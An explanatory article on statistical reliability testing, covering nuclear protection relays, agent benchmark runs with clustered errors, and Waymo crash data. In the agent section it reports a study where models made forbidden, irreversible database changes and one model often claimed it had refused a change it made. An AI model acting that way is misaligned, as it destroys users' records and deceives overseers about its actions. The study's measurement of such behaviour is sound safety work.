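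An error in the profile makes the limit on the failure probability wrong too. When EDF tested relays that protect motors, it gave each of four protective functions a quarter of the weight in every operating sequence, and showed a failure probability below 1% with high confidence. Suppose one of those functions receives 70% of the demands in use. Its failures would then have 2.8 times the weight they had in the test, so a limit of 1% could rise to 2.8%. More tests with the same weights would not correct this.

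### The strain alarm

One of Kuball's cases is an alarm that must sound when the strain measured by a set of gauges changes by more than 60 units over 7 seconds. The first device in the chain calculates the rate of change, and the second, the annunciator, raises the alarm. EDF had no facility for running thousands of tests on the whole chain, so it tested the devices separately.

The rate-of-change device went through more than 3,000 tests of about 60 seconds each. Engineers randomised the size and timing of the changes in strain, and about 10% of the tests included a fault such as a broken wire or a loss of power. The annunciator went through about 3,000 tests of 50 seconds each, with inputs that simulated the rate-of-change device's output.

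At first, the rate-of-change device missed some changes that were only slightly faster than the alarm threshold, because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to a multiple of 5 seconds. Suppose the alarm is set to sound when a reading changes by 60 units in 7 seconds. A steady rise of 9 units per second adds 63 units in 7 seconds, so the alarm should sound. But the device measures the change over only 5 seconds, which is 45 units, so the alarm doesn't sound. EDF changed the configuration to allow for the rounding and ran a new set of tests, which produced no failures.

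The earlier tests no longer counted because the new settings made the device a different policy. Suppose the first round had produced 10 failures in 3,000 tests, and the engineers had repeated only those 10 after the repair. The other 2,990 results would apply only to the old settings. If the new settings caused failures on 0.5% of demands that the old ones had handled correctly, the ten repeats could easily miss the problem. The probability that 3,000 new tests would miss it is about 3 in 10 million.

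A tester who expects more than one round of repair and testing should divide the permitted risk of error among the rounds, as in a sequential test.

The zero-failure bound limits a device's failure probability to 0.1% at 95% confidence after 3,000 tests without a failure. The chain fails on a demand only if at least one device fails, so its failure probability is at most the sum of the two, or 0.2%, however the devices' failures are related. The two 5% risks of error also add up, so the confidence in this sum is 90%. For 95% confidence overall, the tester computes each device's limit at 97.5%. This gives 0.12% per device and 0.25% for the chain, well below EDF's target of 1%. Assuming that the devices fail independently would lower the chain's limit by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

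The calculation requires that neither device failed in testing. The annunciator took longer than expected to respond and to restart after a power loss, and its output unexpectedly flashed when an input changed. EDF consulted the manufacturer, accepted this behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. If the original definition of failure covered such delays, they still count as failures, even though EDF later accepted them. The annunciator's limit also depends on how closely the simulated inputs resemble those the first device actually sends.

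### When failures come in runs

The zero-failure bound also assumes that one test's outcome does not affect the next. But successive failures of the same software tend to be correlated, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) cites two reasons from Lorenzo Strigini's 1996 analysis. The first failure may corrupt the software's stored data, or conditions around the system may be growing steadily more stressful. In their guidelines, Littlewood and Strigini add that an overloaded computer is likely to stay overloaded for a while. Gradually changing inputs can also cause successive failures, because a signal that enters a range the program handles wrongly may remain there for several cycles.

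All these causes make a failure more likely just after another. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that this correlation between tests makes the estimated probability of failure too low.

Suppose a device fails on 0.1% of demands in the long run, but each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, and a new run starts only about once in 10,000 demands. Such a device would complete 3,000 tests without a failure 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. The 3,000 tests therefore carry only about as much information as 300 independent tests, and support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1% rather than 0.1%.

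A tester cannot estimate this correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare. Salako and Zhao therefore allow for uncertainty in both the failure probability and the probability that another failure follows a failure. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the device consistent with what the assessor believed before testing. In some of their scenarios, a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a device will eventually lose confidence as successful tests accumulate. In other scenarios, assuming independence does no harm.

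### Resets, spacing and blocks

The most direct remedy is to restart both the device and the test generator before every test. The restart has to clear everything that could affect the next result, and the test rig has to wait until it has finished. Otherwise, a device that restarts more slowly than its engineers expect, as the annunciator did, could carry state from one test into the next.

Restarting can also remove the conditions that matter in real use. A protection device may run for months before a demand arrives. If one of its timers overflows after 60 days, tests that each begin with a restart will never reveal the fault, however many the engineers run. Littlewood and Strigini recommend giving stored variables suitably random values at the start of each test, but acknowledge that realistic values can be expensive to produce. For a telephone exchange, they suggest that running it under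 load for a while may be the best method.

If frequent restarts are impractical, the tester can run the device continuously and use only tests that are far apart. In the example with runs of ten failures, the correlation between two demands 50 apart is about 0.5%. Using every 50th demand turns 3,000 demands into 60 nearly independent samples, enough for a limit of 4.9%. Spacing works only if the effect of a failure fades, so it does not help when a failure permanently corrupts stored data.

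Treating each block of 50 demands as one sample makes better use of the same data. A block fails if any demand in it fails. Sixty blocks without a failure again support an upper limit of 4.9%, but now on the probability of any failure in 50 consecutive demands. A run of failures can still continue from one block into the next, so the tester should restart the device between blocks if possible.

The best length for a block depends on the claim. Littlewood and Strigini advise testers to choose a period long enough for successive periods to be independent in real operation, such as a whole spacecraft mission or one phase of it. This also avoids underestimating reliability. The device in the example has a 90% chance of handling 1,000 consecutive demands without a failure, but a calculation that assumed independent demands would give 37%.

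### How far testing can go

Even if the tests are independent, the number required soon becomes impractical. The table shows how many tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence, and how long they take on one device if each test takes a minute.

| Limit on failure probability | Clean tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 32 days |
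| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 for systems such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is still 114 years.

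Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to published data on six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Protection devices fit this exception, since a month of tests can represent far more demands than a device will ever face in a station. But demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion per demand is still impractical when each test takes a minute.

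Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Assessment of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure probability is equally plausible before testing, a Bayesian calculation shows that a system that has handled n demands without failure has a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, of handling another n without failure. Confidence that a system will run for a very long time without failure therefore requires a comparably long test or strong evidence of another kind.

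In the nuclear industry, that other evidence goes into a safety case. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes a safety case as the operator's own demonstration of how it achieves and maintains nuclear safety (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries set out what the safety case for critical software should contain. They agree that testing the finished product is not enough, and ask for evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. They consider their positions applicable to machine learning too.

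Considering design records and staff competence as well as test results answers the objection that testing alone cannot justify extreme reliability. Good records and competent staff make serious faults less likely, but no accepted formula converts them into a failure probability of one in a billion. Regulators therefore also limit the reliability an operator may claim for a single system.

### What the UK regulator asks for

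The current UK guide is ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for review in December 2026. It tells inspectors not to accept a failure probability below about 30% for a computer-based system without a robust justification. It gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system.

A claim below 30% normally requires the operator to show that the developers used sound methods throughout production, and a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished system. ONR highly recommends statistical testing as part of the evidence but does not let it replace the rest. For the most critical systems, it also expects analysis of the source code.

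ONR wants the tests to reflect how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Every test must start with the system in the same state and configured as it is in operation. To show a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the operator needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. About 7,000 are enough for 50% confidence, which is typical of best estimates in a model of the whole plant's risk. ONR applies the method only to systems that respond to demands, not to those that control a process continuously.

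If a test fails, the operator must correct the system and test the new version. When the independent examination finds a significant number of faults, ONR also expects the operator to look again at the production process for similar errors elsewhere.

The number of tests has been negotiated. For the protection system of the reactor design later chosen for Hinkley Point C, EDF and the manufacturer Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment. With no failures, these would support an upper limit of about 0.09% on the probability of failure, at 99% confidence. In its 2011 *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the regulator, ONR, still expected 50,000 tests on the final version of the software. EDF's 2017 plan, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, proposed 50,000 tests on the final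 release. With no failures, these would lower the limit to about 0.009%.

ONR expects a second system built from simple hardware where a station needs more protection than can be justified for one computer-based system. At Sizewell B, the required failure probability for the whole protection function was one in 10 million. A typical way to reach this was to multiply one in 1,000 for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary. Unlike the sum for the strain alarm, this product requires the two systems to fail independently. If they tended to fail on the same demands, both could fail as often as once in 10,000 demands. The justification at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still regards how to demonstrate such independence for two complex computer-based systems as an open question.

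## Scoring AI agents on repeated runs of the same tasks

An AI agent is easier to reset than a protection device. The tester can start every run with an empty conversation and a fresh copy of the files or database, so one run cannot influence the next. But good test tasks take a lot of work to write. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, may contain only a few dozen, and testers often run each task several times. If a tester runs 20 tasks 50 times each, the 1,000 runs are not 1,000 independent samples of what the agent will face, because its users will bring tasks that are not among those 20.

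Suppose an agent always fails on 10% of the tasks its users will bring and never fails on the rest. If a tester draws 20 tasks at random and spreads 1,000 runs across them, there is a 12% chance that the agent can do all 20 tasks and every run succeeds. The zero-failure formula for 1,000 independent runs would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 10%. If the tester instead ran 1,000 different tasks once each, the agent would almost certainly fail at least one.

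### What a repeated run is worth

Most agents fail on a task in some runs and succeed in others, so repeating a task adds information. The amount depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. Suppose the tester draws n tasks at random and runs each one m times.

1. Each task has its own failure probability p. The average of p over all possible tasks is q, the failure rate the tester wants to know.
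2. One run on a random task fails with probability q, so its outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success) has variance q(1 − q).
3. Runs on different tasks are independent. Two runs on the same task share the same p, which gives them a covariance equal to the variance of p. Call this covariance ρq(1 − q).
4. The number of failures in m runs on one task has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. The total is mq(1 − q)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].
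5. Adding up n independent tasks multiplies this by n. Dividing the count by nm, to turn it into a rate, divides the variance by (nm)².

The variance of the observed failure rate is therefore

q(1 − q)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for nm independent runs. Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. If all tasks are equally hard, ρ is 0 and repeats reduce the variance as much as new tasks do. If the agent always fails or always succeeds on any given task, ρ is 1 and repeats don't reduce the variance at all.

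With ρ = 0.3 and 50 runs on each of 20 tasks, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 runs therefore have an effective sample size of 1,000/15.7, or about 64 independent runs. Ten runs per task would give an effective sample size of about 54, and no number of repeats on 20 tasks can raise it above 20/0.3, or about 67.

A tester should not put the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula. It describes the precision of an estimated rate, and a clean record contains no failures from which to estimate ρ. The cautious approach is to count each task, with all its runs, as one observation, as with the blocks of demands on a protection device. Twenty clean tasks support an upper limit of 13.9%, at 95% confidence, on the probability that the agent fails on a new task. A single clean run on each task would support the same limit, so the other 980 runs do not lower it.

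### These tasks or new tasks

Repeated runs are valid samples for a claim about the 20 tasks themselves. A developer checking whether an update has made the agent worse at those tasks can treat them as fixed, so only the randomness within each run matters. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the average failure rate over the 20 tasks is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, because the zero-failure bound on an average requires only that the runs be independent. A buyer whose staff will give the agent other work needs a claim about new tasks, and for that claim the runs on each task follow a mixture of product measures, like the runs of the company with two model versions.

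The two claims can have very different standard errors. Suppose the agent fails in 20% of the 1,000 runs and ρ is 0.3. For the fixed tasks, the variance is about q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)/(nm), which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. For new tasks from the same source, the standard error is 5.0 points.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this distinction by defining an evaluation as a draw of tasks followed by runs within each task. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports three runs of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on each of the benchmark's 26 engineering tasks. Holding the tasks fixed and resampling only the runs gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score. The paper also describes resampling the tasks first and then the runs, which is the procedure to use for a claim about new tasks.

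### Error bars for clustered runs

The usual way to calculate the larger standard error comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who adapted a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of results that may be correlated, such as all the runs on one task. The formula is

SE = (1/N) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where s_ic is the score of run i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and N is the total number of runs. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the runs on a hard task all score below average, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

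When every task has the same number of runs, the tester can get almost the same answer by averaging the runs on each task, taking the standard deviation of these averages and dividing it by the square root of the number of tasks. In the example, the 20 failure rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and 22/√20 is about 5 points.

Miller's main examples are questions that share a source. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. Miller also warns that when each question is answered several times, pooling all the answers as independent results gives a wrong standard error.

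The textbook 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the average is normally distributed. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on it for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 independent questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

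In simulations with grouped questions, confidence intervals based on clustered errors were also too narrow when the test set was small. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success probability kept its stated coverage. The simulations favoured this model by drawing the true values from the distributions it assumes, but in further tests with other distributions it generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. With 20 tasks run 50 times each, the relevant sample size is 20, so the warning about small test sets fully applies.

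*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found the same weakness in real results. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems, with many variants made from each template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Estimating ρ beforehand from other questions, then multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, raised it to 93%. The clusters here are templates rather than repeated runs, but the design effect formula is the same.

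### How much agents vary from run to run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary across repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

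With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 0.5% of them in all five of five attempts, and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so the model did consistently well on some tasks and badly on others. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the benchmark, compared with 2.1 points if tasks had been equally hard, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. As an estimate of the model's success rate, the average of the ten scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points for these 500 tasks, but 1.6 points for new tasks of the same kind.

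Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer typically needs nine runs of the benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so this many runs can show which agent is better on SWE-bench Verified but not which will be better on other software problems.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then started looking for the relevant code in slightly different ways, and only one solved the task. Changing the temperature also changes the policy. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had already advised testers not to lower the temperature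 just to reduce noise.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares many agent configurations on four tasks. In 42% of the configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

For safety, a rare harmful action can matter more than the average score. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 office tasks in which they could irreversibly damage a company's records, for example by deleting entries unrelated to the task. The study had 2,128 runs, usually 8 or 16 for each pair of model and task. Every run began with a fresh database, and a program compared the database before and after. This check was necessary because one model often made a forbidden change and then reported that it had refused to make it.

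The highest rate of damage for any model on any task was 12 runs out of 16, so a test with one run per task would miss many of the dangerous model-task pairs. Among the 13 pairs that produced damage during development of the test, a single run would have been clean 80% of the time on average. Among five pairs from models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs on a task that required approval before a change. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Repeating runs is the right method here because the tester wants to know the risk on one particular task.

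Khurdi also uses the zero-failure formula to estimate an upper limit on the share of tasks that always cause damage. None of the 60 held-out model-task pairs caused damage every time, which would give a limit of 4.9%. But the pairs come from running three models on the same 20 tasks. Models may find the same tasks difficult, so the pairs are not 60 independent samples.

The study reports a within-task correlation of 0.21 for damage and cites 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, which used a different kind of score. If the correlation is between 0.21 and 0.5, 50 runs on each of 20 tasks are equivalent to about 40 to 90 independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report this correlation so readers can judge how stable a score is.

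Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models with two scaffolds on 396 tasks, repeating each task three times, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

Khanal and colleagues report that their data violate the i.i.d. assumption, referring to the steps within a run rather than to separate runs. The uncertainty about performance on new tasks comes from having only 99 tasks of each length. DeepSeek V3's success rate on the shortest tasks was 92.9%, plus or minus 5.1 points, the margin that 99 independent outcomes would give. Treating the three runs of each task as independent would have narrowed that margin to 2.9 points.

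Missing runs can bias a score. In the trial run, three models on free accounts reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

### A guarantee with two levels

A clustered standard error measures the uncertainty in an agent's average score over tasks, but an agent with a good average can still fail nearly every run of some tasks. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee about the share of new tasks on which a policy is reliable.

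1. Draw n tasks independently from the distribution of tasks the policy will face.
2. Run the frozen policy m times on each task, with independent runs.
3. For each task, compute an exact lower limit on the success probability. Each limit has a small risk β of being wrong.
4. Choose a required success probability B, and count the tasks whose lower limit falls short of it.
5. Use this count to calculate ε, an upper limit on the probability that a new task has a true success probability below B. The whole statement is correct with confidence 1 − δ.

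If no task falls short, the simplest form of their equation is

(1 − ε)^n = δ/(n + 1) − [1 − (1 − β)^n].

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the n lower limits is wrong. The theorem also allows for a few wrong limits. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the tester see the data before choosing how many to allow for.

Suppose all 50 runs succeed on each of 20 tasks, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.00001. The lower limit on each task's success probability is 0.00001^(1/50), or 79%. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.00238 − 0.00020 = 0.00218, and its twentieth root is 0.736. The tester can state with 95% confidence that at least 73.6% of new tasks have a success probability of at least 79%. If the tester knew that the true success probability of every sampled task was above 79%, the share would be 86.1%.

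Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and navigation problems and compared the certified levels with results from 10 million runs in each. The guarantees held in every environment. The experiments did not include language models, but the theorem makes no assumption about how the policy works.

The guarantee suits an agent that will do the same new task many times, such as a robot moved to a new warehouse. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the buyer needs a limit on the chance that the next run fails on an untested task. The paper notes that standard bounds for this claim can use only one run from each task, because further runs on the same task are not independent samples of a new task and one run on it.

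### Dividing a fixed budget

If new tasks take no effort to produce, a tester estimating the failure rate should run each task once. The table shows how many independent runs 1,000 runs are equivalent to when ρ = 0.3, and the standard error if the agent fails in 20% of runs.

| Tasks × runs per task | Worth in independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 500 × 2 | 769 | 1.4 points |
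| 200 × 5 | 455 | 1.9 points |
| 100 × 10 | 270 | 2.4 points |
| 20 × 50 | 64 | 5.0 points |

When a new task costs c times as much as a run, about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per task gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. With ρ = 0.3, that is about five runs if a task costs as much as ten runs, and about 15 if it costs as much as 100. The tester needs at least two runs on some tasks to estimate ρ.

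The two-level guarantee needs more repeats of each task, because a few runs give little information about the success probability on any one task. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the guarantee depends on how they were divided among tasks. Twenty tasks with 50 runs each gave the result above, a success probability of at least 79% on 73.6% of new tasks. Fifty tasks with 20 runs each, and β = 0.000001, cover 87% of new tasks but guarantee a success probability of only 50% on them. The buyer has to decide whether covering more tasks matters more than guaranteeing a higher success probability.

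New tasks should also come from different sources. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. Similarly, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that spreading a fixed number of tasks over several comparable benchmarks ranks agents more reliably than taking them all from one, because adding tasks to one benchmark cannot remove the uncertainty about whether another would rank the agents differently.

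### Tasks that nobody drew at random

All the formulas for new tasks assume that the tester drew the test tasks at random from the tasks the claim is about. Benchmark developers rarely do this, choosing instead tasks that are interesting, easy to score or available. Miller therefore assumes that the questions came from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but nobody can check it, and the resulting interval applies only to that imaginary population.

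How tasks are chosen can shift the score as well as its uncertainty. When Qiu drew software projects with equal probability and then drew tasks within them, the average score was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full 500 tasks, because small projects counted for more. The usual error bar does not include this shift, and more runs or more tasks chosen in the same way would not reduce it. Khurdi wrote tasks to provoke damage, and so makes no claim about how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

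The claim about the fixed tasks holds even if they weren't selected at random, since it depends only on the runs. To make a claim about other tasks, the tester has to define a real population and sample from it. For example, a company could record the 5,000 requests its staff make in a month, draw 200 at random and run the agent once on each. If none of the 200 runs fails, the agent's failure rate on that month's requests is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to later months only if the requests stay similar.

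## Counting miles from a fleet of driverless cars

A fleet of driverless cars drives on real streets every day, in real weather and among other drivers, so its operator can count miles and crashes and doesn't need a benchmark of invented tasks. It is harder to determine how many independent samples those miles contain.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They applied the zero-failure bound with miles in place of runs. At 95% confidence, the required number of miles is

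n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 518 years, if it has some fatal crashes and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Like any zero-failure bound, the calculation assumes that the miles are independent and that future miles will have the same average risk as those already driven. The length of the unit hardly matters, since counting in tenths of a mile, each with a tenth of the risk, gives nearly the same answer.

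Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that cars and their use normally change, but defends the calculation as a best case, because if a developer's evidence is too weak even when nothing changes, it is also too weak in practice. Independence is also doubtful within a single journey. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the i.i.d. assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor.

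### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million.

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not support a conclusion about fatalities. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

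Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table gives Waymo's crashes per million miles and the company's estimate of the rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

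Waymo calculates a 95% interval for each crash rate with the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of Clopper-Pearson for events spread over a distance. The method finds the smallest and largest expected counts compatible with the observed count, then divides them by the miles driven. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, which gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The upper end is about 15% of the human rate.

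Waymo uses the Clopper-Pearson method for the percentage difference between its crash rate and that of human drivers. If the two rates were equal, Waymo's share of the crashes would on average equal its share of the miles. Given the total number of crashes, the number involving Waymo follows a binomial distribution, so confidence limits on Waymo's share of the crashes can be converted into limits on the ratio of the two rates.

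These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day because Waymo has no suitable mileage data.

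### Differences between cities

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

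None of the crashes was fatal, but 50 million miles without a fatal crash support only an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

The results differed greatly between cities:

| City | Million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
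| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes in so few miles are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is too large to be due to chance. The Poisson method gives a reduction of 66–84% in Phoenix and 4–58% in San Francisco.

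Yet the difference between Waymo's own crash rates in those two cities is small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from the difference in human crash rates, which may partly reflect reporting rules. Arizona counts crashes with at least $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the number of miles. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the parts of the city where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't add unreported crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. The periods and definitions also differ, so more driving would narrow both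 intervals but not make them agree.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

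According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting each stop as a separate car. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes.

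The cars stalled together because they shared a queue. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Replies are quick when 15 arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. Every car still follows the same program, but its wait now depends on requests from hundreds of other cars.

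Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The cars also got in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that such jams may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw makes many runs fail together. The 7,000 crossings were not 7,000 independent tests for such a failure. Crossings made while the queue was short could not show what would happen once it was long, and a trial with ten cars would probably have gone well. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

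The crash statistics could not have revealed the problem either. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so it adds miles to the record but no failures. A developer making a claim about such events has to include them in the definition of failure.

### Choosing the unit of sampling

Suppose 1,000 cars run for 100 days without a failure. If each car on each day counts as one sample, there are 100,000 samples, and the upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.003% per car per day at 95% confidence. That limit is valid if each car fails for reasons that don't affect the other cars, such as a worn sensor.

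A cause that stops the whole fleet at once has had only 100 chances to occur, one a day, so the limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3% per day. The record is therefore consistent with a cause that strikes on about 11 days a year.

If the true probability is 1% per day, the fleet has a 37% chance of completing the 100 days without a failure. The developer would then state a limit of 0.003%, although every car has a 1% chance of failing on any given day.

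Adding cars lowers only the limit for separate failures:

| Fleet and period | Limit per car-day, separate failures | Limit per day, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars, 100 days | 0.003% | 3% |
| 10,000 cars, 100 days | 0.0003% | 3% |
| 1,000 cars, 1,000 days | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

The last two fleets drive the same total number of miles, but the second of them provides ten times as much evidence about shared failures.

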